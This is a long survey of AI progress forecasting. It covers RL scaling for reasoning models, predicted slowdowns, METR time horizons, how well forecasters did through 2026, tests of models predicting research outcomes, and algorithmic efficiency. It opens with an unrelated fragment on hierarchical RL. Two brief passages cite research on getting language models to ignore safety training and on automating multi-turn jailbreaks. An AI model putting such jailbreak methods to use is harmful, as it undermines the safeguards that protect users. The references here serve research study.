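Park and colleagues think two-level hierarchies reduce the build-up of errors but don't eliminate it. They suggest adding more levels or avoiding temporal-difference learning altogether, perhaps with learned models of the environment, linear programming or shortest-path algorithms. There is no basis in their learning curves for preferring one of these over another.

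## Frontier reasoning models and the forecasts of a slowdown, 2024 to 2026

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and published a learning curve for its new training method, which applied RL on a large scale to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Scores rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and in 2025 forecasters used that line to argue that the easy gains would soon run out. Progress was still fast in 2026, but this doesn't settle whether the forecasters had interpreted the line correctly, because the labs changed much more than the amount of RL.

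### The o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams on average, while o1 solved 74 percent in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o had a rating of 808 and o1 had a rating of 1,673. On some language tasks, however, human judges did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

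OpenAI published two charts with these results. One plots o1's AIME score against RL compute, and the other plots it against *inference compute*, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, which grows with the length of its reasoning. Both lines are nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and said only that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pretraining.

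Extending GPT-4o's curve would not have predicted the jump. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the jump to a major algorithmic innovation and notes that OpenAI did not need much more training compute.

### What people expected before o1

Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* says that many leading labs had long wanted to combine language models with the kind of RL behind the Go program AlphaGo. On the day of the release, Jason Rute remarked in a discussion among users of the proof language Lean that the approach resembled what already worked for formal theorem proving, where programs search for proofs and use RL to learn from their successes (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024), in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*). A well-informed forecaster could therefore have predicted the method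 in outline, but the labs' long-standing interest gave little hint of when it would work or how much it would add.

The release of o1 also left the size of later gains unclear. The forum post *scaling laws for verifiable task RL training* criticized the lack of public scaling laws for this kind of training. It argued that spending $100 million usefully on RL might prove impossible if the supply of checkable tasks or the size of the base model set a limit.

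Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives a more general reason why forecasters miss such changes. Extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but it has nothing to extend for tasks that AI cannot do at all. He reproduces the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't include question answering, programming or mathematics. Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a learning algorithm for such tasks exists and gives a rough idea of the computation it needs. This resembles the argument that human scores in Montezuma's Revenge showed DQN's plateau to be far below the best possible play. Forecasters can use this reasoning to expect a better method, but not to predict which one or in what year.

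### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured the slopes of OpenAI's lines. A later version of the o1 charts includes relative figures for compute, and OpenAI showed a longer RL curve when it launched o3, o1's successor. The last column of the table follows from Ord's readings.

| Line | Increase in compute | Score on AIME | Points per tenfold increase |
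|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times the inference compute or, by Ord's rule of thumb, 10,000 times the RL compute. The exact slopes in the table give a somewhat lower RL figure, between about 4,000 and 7,500 times, which is close enough for readings taken off a chart.

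Ord's argument for a slowdown is mainly about how much compute further scaling of RL would take. Suppose that o1's RL used 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much RL then raises total training compute by only 9 percent, from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading labs were not far behind. He allowed for another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from 10 or 100 times more RL. After that, he expected further scaling of RL to require large increases in total compute.

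The same essay makes a bolder estimate that is much less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Jones's work on Hex and a later study by Epoch AI suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute can substitute for 100 times more training compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, Ord concludes that RL alone would need about 1,000,000 times more compute to match one step. But the calculation raises 100 to the power 1.5 × 2, so small errors in either factor greatly change the result. If the factors were 1.2 and 1.8, the answer would be about 21,000.

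Ord's earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), offers a reason for the poor returns. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model roughly 3 bits of new information. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. That result gives it at most 1 bit, and less if success was already very likely or very unlikely. Pretraining therefore provides around 30,000 times as much information per token, and Ord puts the ratio nearer a million for long agent tasks. He adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could raise them, and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web page.

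This can explain why RL needs so much compute, but not, by itself, why the slope is shallow. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount, a log-linear curve would shift right and keep its slope. The curve flattens only if that multiple grows during training. Longer solutions could make it grow. If their length grew in proportion to the number of solutions written so far, total compute would grow as the square of that number, and 100 times the compute would produce only 10 times as many solutions.

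### One company's recipe

Ord's lines describe OpenAI's training up to o3. He checked them indirectly by comparing o3 with GPT-5, which needed about a third as many tokens to get the same results on two benchmarks. He would expect that reduction if GPT-5 had received ten times as much RL. OpenAI has not confirmed the tenfold increase, and a better training recipe could have had the same effect.

In the ScaleRL experiments, published around the same time, changes to the recipe alone raised the ceiling or saved compute. If a lab on Ord's line uses ten times as much compute for RL, its model gains about 15 points. If the lab also adopts a recipe that makes each FLOP as effective as ten were before, the total gain is about 30 points. An outsider who sees only the compute and the score would conclude that the line is twice as steep as Ord thought, even though the old recipe still fits Ord's original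 line exactly.

The gains from RL are also hard to separate from the gains from inference compute. Ord argues that most of the early benefit of RL came from teaching models to use much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a base model may be unable to make use of the same token budget, so the gain from longer reasoning is partly due to RL. Ord accepts this, but his point is that the user then has to pay for the extra tokens in every answer.

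In April 2026 Meta reported that scores for its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with RL steps. The result shows that a second company's training was still improving steadily, and it is sometimes taken as good news for RL scaling. But Ord described the same shape, and training can become too expensive to continue even if the curve stays smooth. Each step also becomes more expensive if the model's solutions grow longer, which a plot against steps does not show. The Qwen3 experiments showed that a curve can be straight over the observed range and still bend later.

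### When RL compute meets total compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 without measuring any slopes. *How far can reasoning models scale* starts from OpenAI's statement that o3, which came out four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. That figure probably refers to RL compute. RL compute can keep growing that fast only while it is a small part of the training budget. After that, its growth has to slow to that of total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

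The date depends on how far RL compute was below that of the largest training runs. OpenAI had not published o1's RL compute, so the essay used DeepSeek-R1, a model with similar scores, as a rough guide. R1's RL training took an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶, at least 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would close that gap in about 8 to 15 months. Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up by about 2026.

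Together with Ord's slope, this gives an idea of the slowdown a forecaster might have expected. RL compute adds 37 to 62 points a year on a benchmark like AIME when it grows tenfold every three to five months, but only about 9 when it grows fourfold a year.

The essay itself was more careful, saying that progress might slow once compute growth slowed, and that a shortage of suitable problems could stall it sooner. But it also raised the possibility that better data and algorithms had caused most of the improvement so far, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly even with slower compute growth. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), published the same month, listed as an open question whether progress would slow substantially when RL caught up with the available compute.

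Other forecasters at Epoch AI expected AI to progress rapidly even as compute grew more slowly. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman discussed growth in training compute slowing from about fivefold a year to 2.5- or 3-fold. They still thought it likely that AI would have basically solved a famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, and one of them would not have been very surprised if it proved the Riemann hypothesis within five years.

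The leading labs rarely publish how much compute they use for RL, so outsiders can't check directly whether it reached its limit when predicted. They can check only whether capabilities slowed down, which is a different forecast.

### A sigmoid fitted to release dates

The most explicit forecast of a plateau came in February 2026 and was based on calendar time instead of compute. It concerns the chart of *time horizons* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. METR had found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months after 2019.

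Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models by release date. A sigmoid grows fastest at its inflection point and then slows, and they estimated that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. They concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth.

The sigmoid had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They measured error in the horizon itself, which their own fit minimised and which gives the latest and longest horizons nearly all the weight. METR had minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 2020 as in 2025.

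They also fitted a model in which a system's horizon is roughly the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. The fit put the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off, because each new technology keeps growth going while the previous one slows down. On this view, exponential progress depends on continued breakthroughs, and a forecaster who extends the METR trend is betting that they will keep coming. The fitted curve stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026 and then bends towards a plateau.

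METR updated its chart on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The simple sigmoid now looks very wrong. That curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours in the spring of 2025, so the implied ceiling is only three or four hours. METR's old trend was also too slow, since doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon from 1.5 hours to about 10 by November 2026. METR has added longer tasks since then, so the old and new figures are not perfectly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between the sigmoid's ceiling and a working week.

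The two-part model is harder to judge. It predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and the continued rise could mean either that one did arrive or that the gains from reasoning had not yet levelled off. Ge and colleagues did not offer the model as a rigorous forecast, and said that people who know the field should judge whether to expect another breakthrough. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the same chart and finds that several growth curves fit, which supports Ge and colleagues' criticism of confident exponential forecasts.

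Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by a stricter test. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two straight lines described these best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration. Recent RL training had not focused on such tasks, but the measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

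### How each group of forecasters did

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). FrontierMath, in the first row of the table, is a set of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. The 80 percent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

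| Forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | Todd | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
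| First major unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described.

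The maths forecast in the last row is the median from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, three months after o1 first appeared. They could have known about the new method, but their median forecast was still wrong by almost three decades. Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a question about methods, because it depended on whether o1 had brought a single jump or a permanently steeper slope. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small step, when it is about as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

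Forecasters did not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on an earlier survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent. The result was 40.7 percent. The forecasts were also about right on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The group's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd made in August 2025 for a year later. Their horizon was short, and o3's score of 24 percent on FrontierMath had already shown how quickly scores could rise. But forecasts with a short horizon were not always accurate. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how a researcher who then joined METR made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January that looked much too conservative a month later.

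Todd's forecasts were also most accurate where RL works best. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro have answers that a program can check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by this time.

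### Equal loss, unequal ability

Todd's 94 percent does not refute Ord's 10,000-fold estimate, because Ord's estimate describes the effect of adding RL compute to one recipe, while a FrontierMath score in 2026 reflects all of a lab's work on a model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and credited work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. A model can therefore reach that score even if its RL curve is as shallow as Ord estimated.

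In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that separate the causes a little. He was replying to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed that labs agree on limits to AI development based partly on *perplexity*, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the RL that comes afterwards. The table gives some of his examples, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index in the table is Anthropic's own summary of general ability.

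| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so RL, longer reasoning and the new recipe, rather than better pretraining, must account for nearly all of the 15.5 points between them. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Tracking loss alone would therefore have missed almost all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

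Kaplan also objects to basing a limit on loss because labs could shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test, and because a cap would push them towards more RL, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He warns against comparing losses between companies, since each measures loss on its own code.

Within OpenAI's series, though, the losses suggest that pretraining mattered a great deal in 2026. Ord had written that RL took over after pretraining stopped scaling well. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open maths problems once the loss reached about 0.76. The loss fell by 0.116 between GPT-4.5 and that level, about four times as much as it fell between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Pretraining had evidently started to improve again. In the chess experiments, models with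 more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If the same is true of large language models, the slope that Ord measured on o1 and o3 would not apply to their successors, even if the RL recipe stayed the same.

Broad indexes do not show clearly whether progress has slowed. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about a year later (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The second rise is slightly smaller, but equal distances on such an index need not mean equal progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the model behind the scale. It adds that the acceleration of 2024 could appear in both this index and METR's time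 horizons because they share the same flaws.

### Data that would separate the causes

To learn how much each change contributed, researchers would have to vary one while keeping the others fixed. Some of these comparisons are public.

| Comparison | Isolates | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One finished model at several token budgets | Inference compute | Good, for o1, o3 and others |
| One base model before and after RL, at the same token budget | The direct effect of RL | Partial, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its likely predecessor |
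| One base model and recipe at several amounts of RL compute | The slope of that recipe | o1 and o3, without absolute figures |
| Two recipes with the same base model and RL compute | The new method | Controlled tests on much smaller models, such as ScaleRL |
| Two base models with the same RL recipe and compute | Pretraining | Small models, such as the chess experiments |

The third row is the most relevant to the forecasts of 2025. OpenAI could train o3's base model with the same recipe and 10 or 100 times as much RL compute, then check whether the score stays on the line. This would require a harder benchmark than AIME, on which o3 already scored close to 90 percent. The test would also produce a model that few customers would want, so a company has little commercial reason to pay for it.

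Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI now does, and gives a first set of figures for Anthropic. If such reports listed RL and pretraining separately, outsiders could check Epoch AI's forecast that the growth of RL compute would slow by about 2026. Outsiders still could not tell what a lab's old training recipe would have achieved with the new compute budget.

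## Predicting which research ideas will work

A new method has no learning curve until somebody trains a model with it. Before that, a forecaster has only a description of the idea and some knowledge of similar ones. Several research groups have tested how well people and language models can predict results from such descriptions. In most of the tests, they predict whether an idea will beat a given alternative, and in a few, by how much. Predicting which ideas researchers will think of next, and when, is a different and harder problem.

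### Choosing between two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a large set of forecasting questions from conference papers. Each question states a research goal and describes two methods, for example two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The forecaster must predict which method won on more of the benchmarks.

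For each pair of ideas, the researchers took both results from the same paper, because results in different papers often depend on settings unrelated to the ideas. Authors tend to describe their own method at length and its rivals briefly, so the researchers took the description of each rival from the paper that introduced it. They required results on at least three benchmarks for each pair. Language models extracted the material, and students then corrected the test questions in several rounds, until only about 2.5 percent of the labels they rechecked were wrong.

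A language model could also answer correctly by remembering the paper. To prevent this, every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. The descriptions leave out all results, and the model could search only for papers published before that date. There are 1,585 test pairs and 6,000 training pairs.

With the search tool but no extra training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly on about 52 percent of the test pairs. Fine-tuning on the training pairs raised this to 77 percent. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent, which suggests that the wording of the descriptions alone doesn't reveal the answer.

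Twenty-five experts also made predictions for 45 pairs on language-model topics, with five experts judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 percent). Someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4 times in 100, so the system probably did better than chance, but its lead over the experts was only seven pairs. Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as a challenging subset, and the system scored 13 percentage points lower on them than on the full set. The experts might also have done better on ordinary pairs.

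The cleanest test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which no model could have seen. The system got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline, so if most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the baseline would also have scored above 50 percent.

### What guessing would score

The experts answered each question once, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The models answered twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and Wen and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 percent, and one that always picked the first idea would score 0. GPT-4.1's 52 percent may therefore reflect some real ability. If its answers were consistent on 80 percent of the pairs, for example,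 it would have been right on 65 percent of those.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, kept 869 for testing, and scored the answers by the same rule. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1 percent, while GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was right on about 71 percent of pairs with fairly close results and about 85 percent of pairs with larger gaps.

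Its training and test pairs used different ideas but came from the same leaderboards and years. On newer results from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best fine-tuned versions scored only 46 to 49 percent, about the same as GPT-5. One version reached 67.5 percent on the test set that Wen and colleagues built. The reason it generated for a choice was often that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

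A system could often pick the winner from a published pair by choosing the newer idea, since researchers rarely publish a method that loses to its baselines. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other superficial differences, such as one idea being more specialised. On average, the system was right 81.3 percent of the time when a difference pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent when it did not. These differences seem to help the system, but they don't explain most of its success.

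### Ideas before and after the experiments

The unpublished projects came from a Stanford study that also shows how hard it is to judge an idea by reading it. In the first stage, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model above those from human researchers. In the second, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic of their choice and spent about 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

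| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ideas. AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They also ended up lower than those of human ideas, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

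Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers who carried out the ideas had changed some details, and in six AI projects they replaced the planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Excluding those six projects did not change the findings.

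A forecaster could correct for the average fall by lowering every AI idea's score by the same amount. A more serious problem is that scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, so reviewers were poor at predicting which projects would score well afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to other kinds of research or to current models.

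### Predicting the size of a gain

In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested newer models on 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). Three language models proposed and implemented the changes, half meant to improve the score and half to lower it. Five models predicted the new score from the description and the code.

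Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82 percent of the ideas, and the weakest model did so for 69 percent. Predictions of size were much less accurate. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights in a program that identifies dog breeds and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose by one standard deviation, measured against all the changes tried on that task.

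Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score. When the real change was 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But any sensible forecaster shows this pattern, because it can't know in advance which ideas will turn out exceptionally well. Someone choosing experiments needs to know the reverse, which is how large the real change tends to be for a given prediction. This follows from the published figures, because the slopes of the two fitted lines multiply to R²:

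(slope of prediction against outcome) × (slope of outcome against prediction) = R²

For Opus 5.5, the first slope is 0.61, so the second is 0.49 / 0.61, or 0.80. When the model predicts a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so its forecasts are slightly too extreme.

These competition tasks are very different from RL on a language model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from the one behind *CUA-GYM*, includes a more similar case. Its 2,653 experiments include 149 variations of an RL recipe that trains a model with 7 billion parameters to write code. Each variation took about 400 GPU-hours on average. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each change. The rank correlation between its predictions and the results was 0.48 when it saw no past experiments, and 0.62 after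 it had read the records of 34.

These forecasts would have helped in choosing what to run. When Claude Opus 5 picked three of sixteen candidates using past records, the best of its three fell short of the best available by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The average shortfall was 2.2 points without the records and 4.2 points for random choices. In one pretraining setup, past records also helped far more than extra reasoning, as did similar past runs in the Tea Leaves benchmark.

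But records from one recipe can be a poor guide to another. A statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, an optimizer that controls how training updates the weights, would improve Nanochat, a small model. It based this on similar changes, which had mostly helped other models. But Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without past records. As in the ScaleRL experiments, the value of a change depended on what else was in the recipe.

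In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. To estimate how much the predictions could improve, they repeated some of the experiments and measured the random variation that no forecaster could predict. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of always predicting the previous score and the limit set by this variation. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

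Even imperfect predictions can save some compute. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose which candidate solutions a research agent should run. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when the model only read about the candidates, and to 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments.

### Foreseeing an idea nobody has stated

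In all these tests, forecasters judge ideas that someone has already had. A forecaster in 2018 who had read descriptions of both RND and Go-Explore might well have picked Go-Explore. But thinking of Go-Explore was most of the work, and nobody could have listed it as a candidate before someone had done that.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested this harder kind of forecast in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026). They gave a model the recent papers on one of 52 machine-learning topics and asked it to propose five ideas that researchers would pursue next. A second model compared the proposals with papers from the following four months. At least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a later paper in 49 to 76 percent of 624 trials, depending on how it condensed the earlier papers.

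However, a vague idea can match many papers. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from an older family, had a match in up to 95 percent of trials, and a separate assessment found that its ideas were broader than GPT-4.1's. Across the models in that assessment, the broadest forecasts had a match about twice as often as the narrowest. Li and colleagues therefore leave open whether any of the models precisely anticipated new work.

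The forecasts are also short-range. One proposal from October 2024 was to automate the search for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. The matching paper came out the same month, so most of the work was probably done before the forecast. A model trained on the later papers may not be forecasting at all. *SciImpact* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which papers will be influential, warns of a similar problem with papers that are already famous.

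*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict a particular paper. A model received the earlier work that a future paper would build on most and had to write that paper's title and abstract. On a scale of 1 to 10 for similarity to the real abstract, GPT-5 scored 5.6, or 5.9 when it could search the older literature. Using one of the earlier papers as the answer scored 4.3. The list of earlier work is a large hint, because choosing what to combine is part of having the idea. When methods had to predict which papers a given team would build on, only about 7 percent of the best method's top guesses were right.

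Changes in the popularity of whole topics were a little easier to predict. Ajith and colleagues forecast how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change from one year to the next. One simple method's forecasts had a correlation of 0.61 with the real changes, but the best R² was only 0.17. As with single experiments, the forecasts were better at ranking the changes than at estimating their size.

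Models that judge experiments well have not yet shown that they can invent methods. In the main part of *TasteVal*, a model designs a series of experiments to solve a research problem, and a second model writes the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no components new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models. The human submissions had none either, so the tasks, which allowed 40 hours on one GPU, may have rewarded skilful combinations of known methods rather than new ones.

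Forecasters don't have to predict a date in any of these studies. Li and colleagues come closest, but their forecasts only have to come true within a fixed period. To predict when a plateau will end, a forecaster would need to know how long researchers will take to find the idea and whether it will work.

### Rare successes and larger runs

Published pairs are also a poor sample of the ideas a lab has to choose from. Both methods in a pair worked well enough to appear in a results table, and ideas that researchers dropped after disappointing early experiments are missing. Suppose 20 of a lab's 1,000 raw ideas would bring a large improvement, and a forecaster judges both good and bad ideas correctly 77 percent of the time. The forecaster would approve about 15 of the good ideas and 225 of the bad ones. Testing only the approved ideas would cut the number of experiments by three-quarters, but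 about 94 percent of those tests would still find no large improvement.

The best evidence also comes from small experiments. The competition programs in the study by Bansal and colleagues had to finish within 15 minutes, while the longest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours. In the ScaleRL study, a recipe could lead early and fall behind later, so a correct prediction about a small run may be wrong about a large one. The code-change test by Zhao and colleagues also used short runs of a small model. A forecaster judging an unfamiliar method in a very large run would have few past records to consult, and past records improved the predictions most.

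## The overall rate of algorithmic progress

Forecasters may be able to predict how much methods will improve in total, even if they can't predict which method will work next, because past trends in overall progress lasted for years even though many of the ideas behind them came as a surprise. Researchers usually measure these trends by the compute needed to reach a fixed result. If a new method matches an old one's score with half the FLOPs, efficiency has doubled, regardless of what changed.

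### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much training compute 15 newer networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test pictures. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

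Most researchers found these gains surprisingly large and regular. At a higher accuracy, the doubling time was almost the same, 17 months. Outside AI, software for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem, also doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, although the analysis came from the head of a company that sells such software. Hernandez and Brown suggest that there may be an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's law for problems that attract a lot of investment.

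The trend looks less smooth when broken down by network. Five networks held the efficiency record in turn, and the first, GoogLeNet, improved efficiency by a factor of 4.3, which is 39 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total also depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

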